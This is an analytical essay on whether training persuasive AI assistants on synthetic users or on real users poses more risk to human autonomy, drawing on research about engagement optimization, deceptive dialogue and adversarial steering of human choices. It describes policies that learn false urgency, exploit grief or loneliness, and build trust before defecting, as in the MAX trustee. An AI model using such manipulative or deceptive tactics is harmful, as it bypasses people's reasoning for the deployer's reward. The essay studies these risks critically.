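# Training AI on synthetic users or on real ones: which is the greater risk to human autonomy?

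## Two ways to train a system that influences people

Companies use AI systems to sell to people, advise them and provide companionship, and they train those systems partly by trial and error. The system says something, the developers score the result, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. In live learning (also called online learning), the system interacts with real users of the product during these trials. In offline optimization, it interacts with synthetic users, which are programs that stand in for people, and the public uses the system only after the trials are over. The choice matters for human autonomy, a person's ability to form beliefs and make choices by their own reasoning, because a system trained to change what people do may learn methods that bypass that reasoning.

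### One shopping assistant, trained both ways

An online shop might use reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning based on trial and error, to train its chat assistant to sell more kettles. The assistant's policy is the rule, held in the trained model, that determines what it says next given the conversation so far. The reward is the number that training tries to raise, such as 1 if the customer buys and 0 if not. Exploration means trying wordings with unknown effects, since a policy that only repeats what has already worked will never find anything better. *Optimizing Conversational Product Recommendation via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the shopping case in similar terms. The agent picks an utterance at each turn, and the reward may come at once, as a friendly reaction, or only at the end, as a sale. The reactions can come from "real users or simulated environments".

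Suppose the shop trains its assistant on real users. On Monday the assistant ends some of its kettle conversations with a comparison of running costs and others with a warning that the price expires in ten minutes. The shop's software records who buys, and by Tuesday an update has made the assistant slightly more likely to use whichever ending sold more. This method needs many customers. If one wording sells to 5% of customers and another to 6%, the shop needs roughly 8,000 customers per wording to tell them apart, by a textbook sample-size calculation. Reinforcement learning has to cope with the same noise, although it does not run a controlled test of each wording. Updates can still be frequent when a product has many users. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has described producing a new version from real users' reactions every five hours.

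Offline optimization uses the same reward and updates, but the assistant has its conversations about kettles with synthetic users instead of real customers. The developers repeat the cycle until simulated sales stop rising, and only then release the assistant. They usually release a frozen policy, one that no longer changes, so customers deal with the same assistant on the first day and six months later.

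A formula makes the difference exact. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, write the probability of a whole conversation $\mathcal{T}$ of $N$ turns as

$$P(\mathcal{T}) = \prod_{t=0}^{N-1} P_U(u_{t+1}\mid c_t)\,P_A(a_{t+1}\mid c_t,u_{t+1})$$

Here $c_t$ is the conversation so far, $P_U$ is the chance that the user says $u$ next, and $P_A$ is the chance that the assistant then answers $a$. Training the assistant adjusts $P_A$. In live learning, $P_U$ depends on how real customers behave. In offline optimization, a program supplies $P_U$, so everything the policy learns about people from the trials comes from that program.

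Simulation also lets developers restart the same conversation, which they can't do with a real customer. In *IB-RL*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a telephone sales agent at ByteDance on simulated customers, with four attempts at each scenario. Training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average and reinforces what the agent did in the better attempts. A live system can only compare conversations with different people on different days.

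### Synthetic users

User simulation is older than chatbots. *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (Balog and Zhai, 2025) defines it as building an agent that mimics how a user interacts with a system, and describes earlier versions that ran on hand-written rules or statistical models of clicks and ratings. Those programs mostly chose from a few actions, whereas a language model can reply to anything in ordinary sentences, which makes it possible to rehearse a sales pitch on one.

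Developers can create a synthetic user cheaply by telling a general-purpose language model to play a person. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) calls this the dominant approach in training assistants. The paper's prompt gives the model a goal and instructions such as "avoid being too detailed in your responses". Developers can also add personas, such as an impatient customer, and they need no human data. The known weakness is that these synthetic users tend to be too cooperative and write too neatly.

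A grounded simulator is a synthetic user that developers have fitted to records of real human behaviour. Suh and colleagues made one by training a language model to predict the human side of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of a million exchanges between people and ChatGPT. Naous and colleagues did the same with about 130,000 conversations from that collection. *Shop-R1* (2025) trains a language model to reproduce human shoppers' actions on a website, along with a rationale for each action. Grounding makes the imitation closer, but it is disputed whether it is close enough for a sales strategy learned on a simulator to work on real people.

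The two methods also get their rewards differently. When a real customer buys a kettle, the shop can record the sale as a reward of 1. When a synthetic customer does, someone has to decide whether that counts as a sale, usually by having another language model judge it. Suh and colleagues had two judge models score each conversation from 0 to 10. Naous and colleagues built the judgment into the simulated user, which generates a private thought about the assistant's last answer and a rating from 1 to 5 before each reply. Those ratings can serve as the reward, and dropping the separate judge cut the computing needed for a training run by more than half. But the people in the WildChat transcripts never gave such ratings. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred them from the text, so the simulated satisfaction used to train the assistant is based on one model's guesses about what people felt.

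### Stored logs and mixed methods

Developers can also train on stored logs of real people's behavior, which requires no synthetic users and no new trials on people. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, did this with Jingyan, the shopping agent of the Chinese retailer JD.com. Using about 7,000 sessions that had ended in a purchase, they rewarded the model for ranking the purchased item near the top of its recommendations. They also trained it on customers' follow-up remarks, such as a demand for same-day delivery that the agent had missed.

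"Online" in that title refers to feedback that a deployed product had already collected. *RealWorldShop* (2026), a benchmark and training recipe for shopping agents, uses the word for answers the model generates afresh during training. Neither kind of training updates the model on the customers it is currently talking to.

Logs have a limit that simulators lack. They hold customers' reactions to what the assistant actually said. If it never used a countdown, nobody can find out from the logs how customers would have taken one. Zhang and colleagues avoid the difficulty by rewarding the model for picking out a purchase that has already happened, which is a task of prediction and a fairly tame one. A synthetic user returns some reaction to any sentence at all, correct or not. That is why training on synthetic users can turn up influence strategies that no salesperson has ever tried, while training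 on logs mostly stays near what somebody has already done. (An influence strategy is any repeatable way of changing what people believe, choose or do, legitimate or not.)

In practice, companies mix these methods. ByteDance's sales agent, for example, phones people who might buy a car and tries to get them to agree to a follow-up contact on the messaging app WeChat. Wang and colleagues first trained it to imitate about 50,000 transcripts of real sales calls, which they say the company collected with the customers' consent. They then used reinforcement learning against 3,000 simulated customer profiles, each with 28 attributes. The simulated customer was also being trained, with a reward for behaving realistically, so its behavior changed as the agent learned. The larger of their two models won agreement from 62.8% of the test profiles in at least one of three calls after imitation alone,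 and from 89.6% after reinforcement learning. GPT-5.5 played the test customers, so neither figure measures success with real people.

Training on logs can also resemble live learning. Zhang and colleagues note that their method suits periodic updates as new logs come in. A company that retrains every month on the previous month's conversations is close to learning live with a delay, particularly if it deliberately varies the assistant's wording to see the effect.

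### Persuasion, manipulation and autonomy

An assistant rewarded for sales might learn to explain kettles better, which is harmless, but it might also learn to trick customers, because the reward does not distinguish a good explanation from a trick. Developers can write a reward that does somewhat better. The one in *RealWorldShop*, for example, subtracts points for product claims that the catalogue does not support. But to write such a reward, developers have to specify what counts as a trick.

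*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes autonomy as the capacity to make meaningfully independent decisions. It divides this capacity into competence (being able to think a choice through and act on it) and authenticity (being able to endorse one's reasons, on reflection, as one's own). This account fits the shopping case well. People don't have to reflect on every purchase to be autonomous, so long as they could in principle.

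Susser and colleagues argue that persuasion does not undermine autonomy, because it offers people reasons they can evaluate. Coercion openly narrows people's options until only one is rational. Manipulation targets weaknesses in how people make decisions, without their knowing it. An assistant that compares the running costs of kettles is persuading. One that invents a deadline is deceiving, which they treat as a special case of manipulation. An assistant could also manipulate without saying anything false, for example by holding back its most expensive offer until a customer's messages suggest that she is tired or anxious. For Susser and colleagues, manipulation harms the process of deciding, even if the kettle is good and the customer ends up better off, although a large enough benefit can outweigh that harm.

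Their definition fits a trained policy awkwardly because it requires manipulation to be intentional. A policy can learn to state false deadlines because they sold more kettles, without anyone intending to deceive customers, and the shop's managers may not know that it happens. For trained systems, it makes more sense to define manipulation by how the influence works. Influence is manipulative if it succeeds by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons they can assess. AI researchers who test for manipulation take roughly this approach. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as strategic and covert influence that interferes with or bypasses deliberation, and scores conversations for fifteen tactics, including false urgency, fabrication and faked authority. The conversations cover five settings, including consumer advice, and the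 "user" is again a language model.

Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argue against Susser and colleagues that manipulation does not always reduce autonomy. They imagine an app that urges its users to throw off social convention and choose their own goals. One user, Cordula, stops seeing several old friends, takes up triathlon training, and endorses these changes on reflection. Klenk and Hancock think that she is autonomous by the usual tests, but that the app has still manipulated her because of its hold over her life. The example is not decisive, because Cordula chose the app and knows what it is for. Susser and colleagues could reply that the influence is hardly hidden and therefore is not manipulation in their sense. Even if they are right, evidence that an assistant uses manipulative tactics does not show how much autonomy its users lose, and Klenk and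 Hancock call for empirical work to find out.

### Two separate wrongs

A shop can wrong its customers in two ways here, and either can happen without the other.

Training on real users can make them test subjects without their consent. The customer who saw the countdown on Monday saw it because the shop wanted to know whether countdowns work. She came to buy a kettle, and the shop also used her to learn how to sell to the next person. If autonomy means acting towards ends one has chosen, the objection is that she never chose this one. The same objection applies to the customer who got the honest comparison of running costs, since he was in the experiment too. The wrong is surely slight when both wordings are honest and the stakes are the price of a kettle. It is greater if the shop is finding out which customers panic.

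Or the shop can steer customers with a finished strategy. It has a policy that sells by inventing deadlines, and it applies that policy to everyone who asks about kettles. The shop can use a frozen policy on millions of people without experimenting on any of them.

Offline optimization removes nearly all of the unconsented experimenting. Some remains with grounded simulators, which need records of real people who may not have agreed to that use. Offline optimization does not by itself reduce the steering. Live learning can experiment on people without their consent and steer them at the same time, because a tactic that works in one day's experiment becomes part of the system's policy the next day.

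Simulation spares the public the trial and error. It also lets developers search through far more influence strategies than any shop could try on its customers, and the winning strategy is fully developed by the time it reaches the public. Live learning is a slower search and exposes real people to every failed attempt, but the customers' refusals and complaints arrive while the strategy is still being developed.

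People disagree about which method is riskier mainly because of three questions. The first is how well effects found on synthetic users transfer to real people. If they transfer poorly, the larger search that synthetic users allow mostly yields strategies that fail on real customers. The second is how many people each method harms when both pursue the same reward, counting people in the trials as well as those who encounter the finished product. The third is oversight, meaning what a company, an auditor or a regulator can inspect before anyone is exposed and what they can still stop afterwards.

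## The case for synthetic users: sparing people from trial and error

A system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, and in live learning it makes them on customers. A shop can't avoid this, because it explores partly to find out which wordings are harmful. Defenders of synthetic users conclude that the trials should be run in a simulator, where a cruel wording wastes some computing time but can't hurt, as it might in live learning, a recent widow who never agreed to take part.

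### How many people a live test needs

The estimate of roughly 8,000 customers per wording, for telling a 5% purchase rate from a 6% one, comes from the usual formula for sample size:

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

Here $p$ is the average purchase rate (5.5%) and $d$ is the difference between the two rates (one percentage point). The term $p(1-p)$ measures how much individual yes-or-no decisions vary. The 16 comes from two conventions. The shop accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With these numbers, $n$ is about 8,300.

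Halving the difference a test must detect roughly quadruples the number of customers it needs, so small improvements take very large tests to find. Telling 5% from 5.5% takes about 32,000 customers per wording. In *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, Kohavi and Longbotham (2023) recommend at least thousands of users for any such test, and note that large sites use hundreds of thousands or millions to detect small changes.

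A shop that tests ten wordings needs about 83,000 customers, or roughly twice as many if it wants to compare every wording with every other and still keep false alarms rare. If two of the wordings exploit grief or loneliness, about 16,600 customers in the smaller test will receive one of them. One might ask whether there is somebody the customer misses having tea with, and the other might say that the assistant has enjoyed the company and will be sad if the customer leaves without a kettle. Most of these customers probably won't be affected, but the shop can't know in advance who will be.

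Much of this exposure doesn't even benefit the shop. Kohavi and Longbotham report that only a third of the ideas tested on Microsoft's experimentation platform improved the metric they were meant to improve. They also cite estimates that about 10% of Google's experiments led to business changes and that Netflix considered itself wrong about 90% of what it tried. An idea that fails to raise sales isn't necessarily harmful to customers, but employees had thought these ideas good enough to build, whereas a policy that explores at random doesn't screen what it tries.

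### Why bandit algorithms only partly help

Companies can reduce these numbers without simulation. A conventional test splits customers evenly until it ends, so half of them get the worse design throughout, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. A bandit algorithm instead shifts customers towards the better options as results come in. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Adaptive Experimental Design* describes a gambler facing several machines that pay out at different rates. He has to spend some coins to learn which is best, and he wants to put the rest into that one.

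The simplest version has a single setting, ε, which is the fraction of conversations in which the algorithm picks a wording at random. In the rest, it uses the wording with the best results so far. With ten wordings and ε at 10%, each wording other than the leader goes to 1% of customers. If the algorithm finds the leader early and neither manipulative wording is in the lead, the two together reach about 1,700 of the 83,000 customers, a tenth of the number in the conventional test.

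If the question about tea sells best, that wording gets 91% of customers instead, and the two manipulative wordings together reach about 76,000 people. The algorithm is working correctly in both cases. It favours whatever earns the most reward, and the only reward here is a purchase. Bandits therefore send more people to manipulative wordings that work, and protect them only from those that fail.

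A conventional test could also end with the shop adopting the manipulative wording for everyone, but somebody usually looks at the results first. A bandit makes the switch during the experiment, without anyone deciding to. If the shop runs the bandit on synthetic customers, the algorithm will favour the same kind of wording, but the developers can read it before any real customer does.

### The ethics of exploration

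In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) named this practice "autonomous experimentation". The researchers, then at Microsoft, noted that computer scientists had long run large experiments on users, but systems were now starting to run them on their own. They thought the ethical questions were urgent because similar methods could reach transport and healthcare, where people can't easily opt out. They also asked whether the common safeguards would work on such systems. When they presented the work, they applied three principles from the ethics of research on human subjects. Respect for persons requires protecting users' autonomy, beneficence requires minimizing the risk to them, and justice requires distributing that risk fairly.

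Experiments are hard to distribute fairly, even when an algorithm treats everyone alike. Greene, Shmueli and Ray (2023), in *Taking the Person Seriously*, observe that among millions of users, some will by chance receive a long run of bad exploratory actions. For example, if each user gets ten messages and the system picks 10% of messages at random, about 1,600 users in every million get at least five random ones. People who use the product more also get more of the experiments, and on a companion app they may well be the loneliest users.

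Trial and error on real users also raises a problem of respect for persons. Greene and colleagues argue that nobody can specify in advance what an exploring system will do, because its random actions help determine what it learns and does next. A company that wanted to ask users' permission would therefore struggle to say what the permission was for. They contrast such experimentation with clinical and academic work on changing people's behaviour, which normally requires consent and an ethics review.

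Their main technical proposal is to use simulators. Engineers already train robots and self-driving systems in simulation before letting them near people, and simulated data costs almost nothing. Greene and colleagues suggest using simulated users to find out when a reward leads to harmful behaviour, and to test rewards that count users' well-being or autonomy. Simulation would also reduce the need to collect data on real people and to modify their behaviour without consent. They concede in a footnote that this is a "double-edged sword", since a platform could use simulated copies of its users to get better at controlling them.

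Some people dispute that experimenting without consent is the main wrong. A 2015 post at Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center summarizes an argument its author made with the psychologist Christopher Chabris. In their view, people object when a company tries practice A on some customers and B on others, but not when it imposes an untested A on everyone. The author calls this the "A/B illusion" and argues that the experiment is sometimes the more ethical choice.

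This is a good argument against companies that follow their intuition. It is weaker against simulation, because a shop that tries A on synthetic customers has done some testing. How much weaker depends on how well the simulated reactions predict real ones. If they predict them poorly, real customers are in effect getting an untested A. The argument also works best when people have reason to think that both options are acceptable. An algorithm that generates its own wordings may try some that no employee has judged acceptable, or even read.

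### Chai's experiments on its users

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used its customers' behaviour to make them talk longer and come back more often. The technology is old, but few companies have published this much detail about optimizing for engagement on real people.

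Chai's chatbot was GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, which the company had trained further on novels. For each reply, the chatbot wrote four candidates. A much smaller model scored them, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one. Chai had trained this scoring model on user behavior drawn from 50 million partial conversations. In one version, a reply counted as good if the user kept talking after it, and in another, if the user didn't press the button for a different reply.

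The company then ran live tests in which it randomly assigned users to a chatbot with or without the scoring model, and usually compared the length of their conversations over twelve hours. With 12 million training examples, rewarding continued conversation made conversations 51% longer. The largest gain the paper reports is 70%. Each tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points, which gives a company a strong reason to record as many conversations as it can.

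Chai then tested the versions that did well on new users for thirty days, with at least 10,000 users in each group. Relative to the plain chatbot, the version that rewarded continued conversation lengthened conversations by 24% and raised the share of users still active on day 30 by 12%. Rewarding replies that users didn't reject lengthened conversations by only 4%, but raised retention by 25%. Combining the two raised retention by 30%, with a margin of error of 4.5 points. The version that did best on conversation length was therefore the worst of the three at keeping users, and Chai needed to observe real people for a month to learn this.

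Chai also slowed its chatbot down to see how users would react. One extra second per reply shortened conversations by 3%, and two seconds shortened them by 6%. The harm was trivial, but Chai deliberately gave these users a worse product.

The paper is an unfinished preprint, with "X%" in place of some results, and the company's own staff wrote most of it. Its main text has no section on consent or ethics. Chai measured conversation length, rejected replies, star ratings and retention, but not whether users were better off. Some may have just been enjoying a better chatbot. The case for synthetic users doesn't depend on proving that they were worse off. Nobody knew beforehand what thirty days with a more engaging companion would do to new users, and the study wasn't designed to find out.

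The case also shows that simulators can replace trials of what an AI should say much more easily than trials of what becomes a habit for users. A synthetic user can react to a reply, but it has no free time to fill and doesn't come back after a month unless a developer has written a rule for when it should.

### Training deception out

Besides avoiding harm during the trials, simulation can make the finished product more honest. To teach a sales assistant honesty by trial and error, developers have to let it try deceiving somebody, notice when it does, and penalize it. If they trained it on real customers, it would deceive thousands of people in the process.

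Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, did this with language models on both sides of the conversation. In their four tasks, a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist urges a patient to live more healthily, a charity worker asks for a donation, and two parties bargain over a set of items. The speaker knows the relevant facts, and the listener is not told to suspect a lie.

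The researchers measured how far the speaker moved the listener's beliefs away from the truth, which they call belief misalignment:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\left(\lVert \phi - b_n \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_0 \rVert_1\right)$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of facts, each marked 1 for true or 0 for false. The listener's beliefs are $b_0$ at the start and $b_n$ after the speaker's $n$ messages, and the bars mean adding up the gaps between belief and fact. Suppose a house has no garage, and the buyer starts out thinking it 50% likely to have one. Four messages later she thinks it 90% likely, and her other beliefs haven't changed. The gap has grown by 0.4, so the score is 0.4 divided by 4, or 0.1. The published scores are on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means more deceptive. Such data would be hard to collect in a shop, because someone would have to keep interrupting customers to ask what they believed.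 In the simulation, another language model estimates the listener's beliefs from the conversation.

To check the measure, the researchers had 20 people rate 60 of the conversations for deceptiveness. Belief misalignment had a correlation of 0.79 with their ratings, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements. The count may have matched the ratings less closely because a seller can mislead a buyer without saying anything strictly false, for instance by calling a small house "quite spacious".

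The researchers tested eight models without telling them to deceive anyone and reported deception in about 26% of the speaker's turns. Instruction tuning, the usual training that makes a model helpful and safe, had mixed effects. In the nutrition task, it cut the misalignment score of Meta's smaller Llama 3.1 model from 0.44 to 0.13. In the house task, where deceiving the buyer helps the seller, it raised that model's score from 0.37 to 0.49 and the larger model's from 0.20 to 0.67.

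Abdulhai and colleagues then trained the smaller model, before any instruction tuning, on about 9,700 simulated house conversations. They tried several methods, including PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a reward for keeping the buyer's beliefs close to the truth. These are the main results on conversations held back from training:

| Seller in the house task | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
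| --- | --- | --- |
| Small model before training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Small model with ordinary instruction tuning | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Large model told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Small model trained to imitate a filtered set of conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Small model trained with PPO against deception | 0.40 | 0.11 |

PPO reduced misalignment to 0.11, 77.6% below the instruction-tuned model. The large model was very deceptive even when instructed to be truthful. The researchers say that PPO achieved this without a significant sacrifice in performance, but task reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40. That figure is rough because individual conversations varied a lot, but a drop of that size would matter to a business. Imitating filtered conversations looks like the easier choice for a business, because it removed a good part of the deception without lowering task reward.

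The 77.6% figure warrants caution because it comes from one task with simulated buyers. The model was also trained and scored on the same measure, so some of the improvement may reflect better scores from the model that estimates beliefs rather than better behavior. The measure's 0.79 correlation with human ratings doesn't rule this out.

The measure also misses some kinds of manipulation. If the buyer already wrongly believes there is a garage and the seller says nothing about it, her beliefs don't change and the seller gets no penalty. The question about tea with a lost friend would get no penalty either, since it exploits grief without making the customer believe anything false about the kettle. Developers would need a separate measure for that kind of manipulation, and they would have to trust a synthetic customer to react to grief the way a person does.

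### The people simulators represent worst

The most serious objection to this case concerns people like the bereaved customer. A policy trained on synthetic users learns how to treat people from the simulator. If the simulator portrays ordinary customers well but bereaved, confused or desperate ones badly, the policy will have learned nothing useful about the people it could harm most. Those people will be spared the trials during training but will still face the policy's mistakes once the shop starts using it.

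There are good reasons to expect such gaps. Balog and Zhai write that a simulated population should include variation and outliers instead of just copying average behaviour. They also warn that simulators built on language models are prone to "behavioural hallucination" and are difficult to give human cognitive limits. The second weakness matters a great deal here because manipulation works on people whose judgment is impaired at that moment, and a language model playing a distraught customer may still reason quite well.

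Live learning has a similar problem, though. Suppose one customer in 200 is recently bereaved. In a live test with 8,300 people per wording, about 42 of them would be bereaved, and at the usual purchase rate two of those would buy a kettle. Two sales are too few to show how the wording affects bereaved customers. To detect a difference of one percentage point among them, the shop would need 8,300 bereaved people per wording. So the shop exposes vulnerable people to the test without learning how it affected them, unless they complain.

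A simulator can supply 8,300 bereaved customers in an afternoon. Balog and Zhai see this as an advantage because developers can make sure that small groups are fairly represented and can deliberately stress-test a system's safeguards. But if the simulated customers are all wrong in the same way, simulating 8,300 of them will give the shop a precise but wrong answer. Fitting the simulator to real conversations, as Suh and colleagues did, helps only if the records include enough bereaved customers and there is some way to identify them. Collecting those records would bring back part of the intrusion that simulation was supposed to avoid.

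Trials on programs still spare real people those trials, but the objection does show that a product isn't necessarily safe just because nobody got hurt while the developers were training it. Greene and colleagues don't assume that it is. They propose simulation first, then small trials with people who have agreed to take part. Kohavi and Longbotham likewise advise companies to begin a live test with a small percentage of users to catch egregious errors. Those users would be the first real people that an assistant trained entirely on synthetic customers had dealt with. If the shop has a million customers and starts with 1%, about 50 will be recently bereaved. That is too few for a problem to show up in the sales figures, so somebody would have to read the conversations to find it.

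## The case against synthetic users: search without the limits real people impose

A company can test only so many influence strategies on real customers. They arrive at their own pace, they cost money to attract, and some of them complain or leave when an assistant treats them badly. The case against synthetic users is that these limits protect people, and a company escapes them when it moves the trials into a simulator.

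### Searching ten thousand wordings

A live test needs about 8,300 customers per wording according to the sample-size formula, so testing 10,000 wordings would take about 83 million people. A shop with a million customers a year would need 83 years. A simulator could run the same test as 83 million short conversations between two programs. Assuming each conversation costs one cent of computing, the test would cost 830,000 dollars, and with enough computers it could be over in days.

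The developers could probably manage with far fewer conversations. Live tests need thousands of customers because each customer gives only a yes or a no. Some simulators output the probability of a choice, so developers don't have to estimate it from sales and refusals. They can also put the same simulated customer, with the same budget and mood, through all 10,000 pitches, whereas a real customer's reaction to a second pitch would be affected by the first.

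Blind search has diminishing returns, so a large number of trials is less alarming than it sounds. Suppose the wordings' true purchase rates follow a bell curve around 5%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. On average, the best of 10 wordings will then have a purchase rate of about 5.8%, and the best of 10,000 about 6.9%. Running a thousand times as many trials makes the gain over the 5% average only about two and a half times as large.

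There are two problems with taking comfort from this. First, purchase rates may not follow a bell curve, because a few tricks may work far better than everything else. If one wording in 5,000 is such a trick, a test of ten wordings will almost certainly miss it, while a test of 10,000 will include two on average. Second, reinforcement learning uses earlier results to guide its search, and it can search over whole conversations. With ten things to say at each of five turns, there are 100,000 routes, and some tactics only work in combination, such as doing the customer a small favour early and mentioning it when she hesitates.

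Some engineers describe escaping the limits of live testing as a benefit. *SimGym* (Li, Malik and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator built at Shopify, which provides software for online shops. According to the paper, live tests take weeks and can give customers a worse experience before anyone reverses the change, so merchants become cautious and choose small, safe changes over bold redesigns. In the simulator, AI agents modelled on each shop's own traffic browse two versions of a storefront, and a test takes less than an hour. The paper is about the look of web pages, where bold changes are mostly harmless. But the same caution would stop a merchant from trying a sales pitch that might disgust people, and a simulator would remove that caution too.

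### Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan's experiments

The search argument needs evidence that a strategy found on simulated people can work on real ones. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) gave the clearest early demonstration in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They built programs that steer people's choices in simple games and trained the programs entirely on a model of human players.

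Their method has three steps. First, people play a game without anyone trying to steer them, and the researchers train a neural network, the "learner model", to predict each choice from what has happened so far. Second, the researchers freeze the learner model and use reinforcement learning to train another program, the "adversary", against it. The adversary controls something in the game, such as when a player wins, and earns a reward when the simulated player behaves as the researchers intend. Third, the adversary plays against new people.

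The learner model is a recurrent neural network, which means that it carries a running summary of the game from one turn to the next. Training adjusts its parameters $\Theta$ to minimize

$$L(\Theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log \pi_t^n(a_t^n)$$

Here $a_t^n$ is what person $n$ did on turn $t$, and $\pi_t^n(a_t^n)$ is the probability the network gave to that choice. The sum gets smaller as the network assigns higher probabilities to what people did. In the terms of the kettle shop, this is a grounded simulator.

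It was also tiny. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan's *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* lists ten cells (the units that hold the running summary) for the network in the first task with people and three for the network in the last.

The researchers write that training the adversary directly on people would be possible in principle but unfeasible in practice, because people take time to respond and the training needs so many samples. They add that a model needs only data from the ordinary game, which may already exist, and that this reduces the burden on people. So the method spared people from trial and error, as its defenders would hope, but it also allowed a search that the researchers thought they could not have run on people.

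In the choice task, a player repeatedly picks one of two squares and gets a smiley face or a sad one. Before each pick, the adversary decides whether each square would win. The aim is to make the player prefer one square, the target. The adversary must allocate exactly 25 wins to each square over the game, so it can't simply assign more wins to the target.

The learner model was built from the data of 484 people who had played in an earlier study. The adversary got this model to choose the target 76.4% of the time, and got 157 new people, recruited on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, to choose it 70% of the time. Chance is 50%, so the effect was 26.4 points in simulation and 20 points in people, which means about three-quarters of it carried over. The researchers suggest that the effect may have been smaller in the new people because the two groups differed.

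The adversary relied mainly on timing. It first made the target win repeatedly. Once the simulated player had settled on the target, the adversary assigned wins to the other square, where the player wouldn't see them (the researchers call this "burning" them), and let the target win only occasionally, to save its wins for later. If the player tried the other square, the adversary briefly made the target win more often. Some simulated players tended to return to the target after a loss on the other square, so the adversary placed a win there just after they had left.

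These tactics were specific to human players. The researchers also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, using a model fitted to 1,000 simulated Q-learners. Against the model of human players, that adversary's target share fell to 58.1%. The adversary trained on the human model reached only 55.2% against the model of Q-learners. A simulator that misrepresented how people learn would therefore have produced a much weaker strategy. When the simulator was nearly exact, the strategy worked almost as well on the real learner. The Q-learning adversary's target share was 73.8% against its model and 73.4% against the real algorithm.

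The adversary exploited the way people learn from experience without showing them anything false. If players picked a square that had a win assigned to it, they got the win. Few of the safeguards that developers write into rewards would detect this. A penalty for false product claims, for example, would have been zero throughout.

In the go/no-go task, a player has 350 turns and must press the space bar when one shape appears (90% of the time) and hold back when another does. The adversary orders the shapes to cause as many mistakes as possible, without changing how many there are of each. The researchers fitted the learner model to 770 people who had seen the shapes in random order. They then tested the adversary's order on 139 others, who made 11.7 mistakes on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

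That is 23% more mistakes, a modest effect, but the adversary could change only the order of the shapes and received no information about the individual player. It exploited a general tendency for people's attention to slip later in the task, moving more of the rare shapes towards the end without bunching them so closely that players would become alert. A frozen script can exploit such a weakness if enough people share it.

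The trust task is the closest of the tasks to a business relationship. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units of money and decides how much to give a trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee decides how much of it to return. People played the investor, and the adversary played the trustee, which could return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The learner model was trained on the choices of 232 people who had played against random repayments.

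The researchers trained two adversaries against the same model. One, called MAX, had to earn as much as possible for itself. It returned a lot in the early rounds, until the investors trusted it, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. When somebody invested very little early on, it returned up to 75% to encourage them. With 209 real investors, it earned significantly more than the random trustee had.

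The other adversary, called FAIR, had to leave both players with equal totals. It also started with generous repayments if investments were low, because a very small investment leaves a gap that no repayment can close. Later repayments were meant to even out the earnings. If the investor handed over 10 of the 20 units, FAIR received 30 and returned about a third, so each ended the round with about 20. With 155 real investors, the gap between the two players' earnings was significantly smaller than under either MAX or random repayment.

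MAX and FAIR differ in their reward. MAX's reward in each round was its earnings, which were three times the investment minus the repayment. FAIR received nothing until the last round, and then a penalty equal to the difference between the two players' total earnings. The same model of people and the same training method worked equally well for producing an exploitative partner and a fair one. Synthetic users therefore don't lead to exploitation by themselves, and developers could use them to search for strategies that help people cooperate. But whether they are used for exploitation or cooperation then depends only on the reward a company chooses.

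The search behind these results was large for the number of people involved. For the choice task, the researchers trained the adversary with 18 combinations of settings, saved nine versions from each training run, and tested each version on 2,000 simulated participants. That is 324,000 simulated participants, not counting training, or about 670 for each person whose choices went into the model. For the trust task, they tested three saved versions from each of 18 combinations in 15,000 simulated games per version, a total of 810,000 games for each adversary.

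Researchers working with real people would have used fewer participants, but testing each of the 162 versions in the choice task on even 50 people would still have taken 8,100 people, before any training. Dezfouli and colleagues needed 157 people, who were tested on only the winning version.

### Why nobody gets a warning

An assistant trained on real customers starts out clumsy. In its first week it might tell a customer that a price expires in ten minutes, then tell her the same thing an hour later. She tells her friends or posts a picture of the two messages. The shop hears about it, and perhaps a journalist does too, while the trick is still crude and only some customers have seen it. If the shop had trained the assistant on synthetic users, only programs would have seen the crude version, and the first real customer would get a version that no longer made such mistakes.

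In the trust task, a trustee that learned on real investors would have repaid at random at first, then probably kept too much too early. Investors would have stopped investing, and some would have concluded that the other player was cheating. The 209 people who played against MAX had no such warning, because it already repaid well in the early rounds and kept everything in the last round, when they could no longer respond.

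A frozen policy also removes some of the clues that people use to notice manipulation. An assistant that learns live changes from week to week and differs between customers, so customers can compare versions. A frozen policy has no earlier period to compare with, so an unusual number of complaints in the first month looks normal for the product.

The missing complaints also matter for training. A real customer who resents a pitch may return the kettle, write a bad review or buy elsewhere next time, and some of that reduces the shop's sales even if its developers never thought about resentment. Synthetic customers do none of this by default, and they don't learn from one conversation to the next. Real shoppers learn that the countdown always restarts, but a simulator can supply a customer who has never seen one as often as the developers like.

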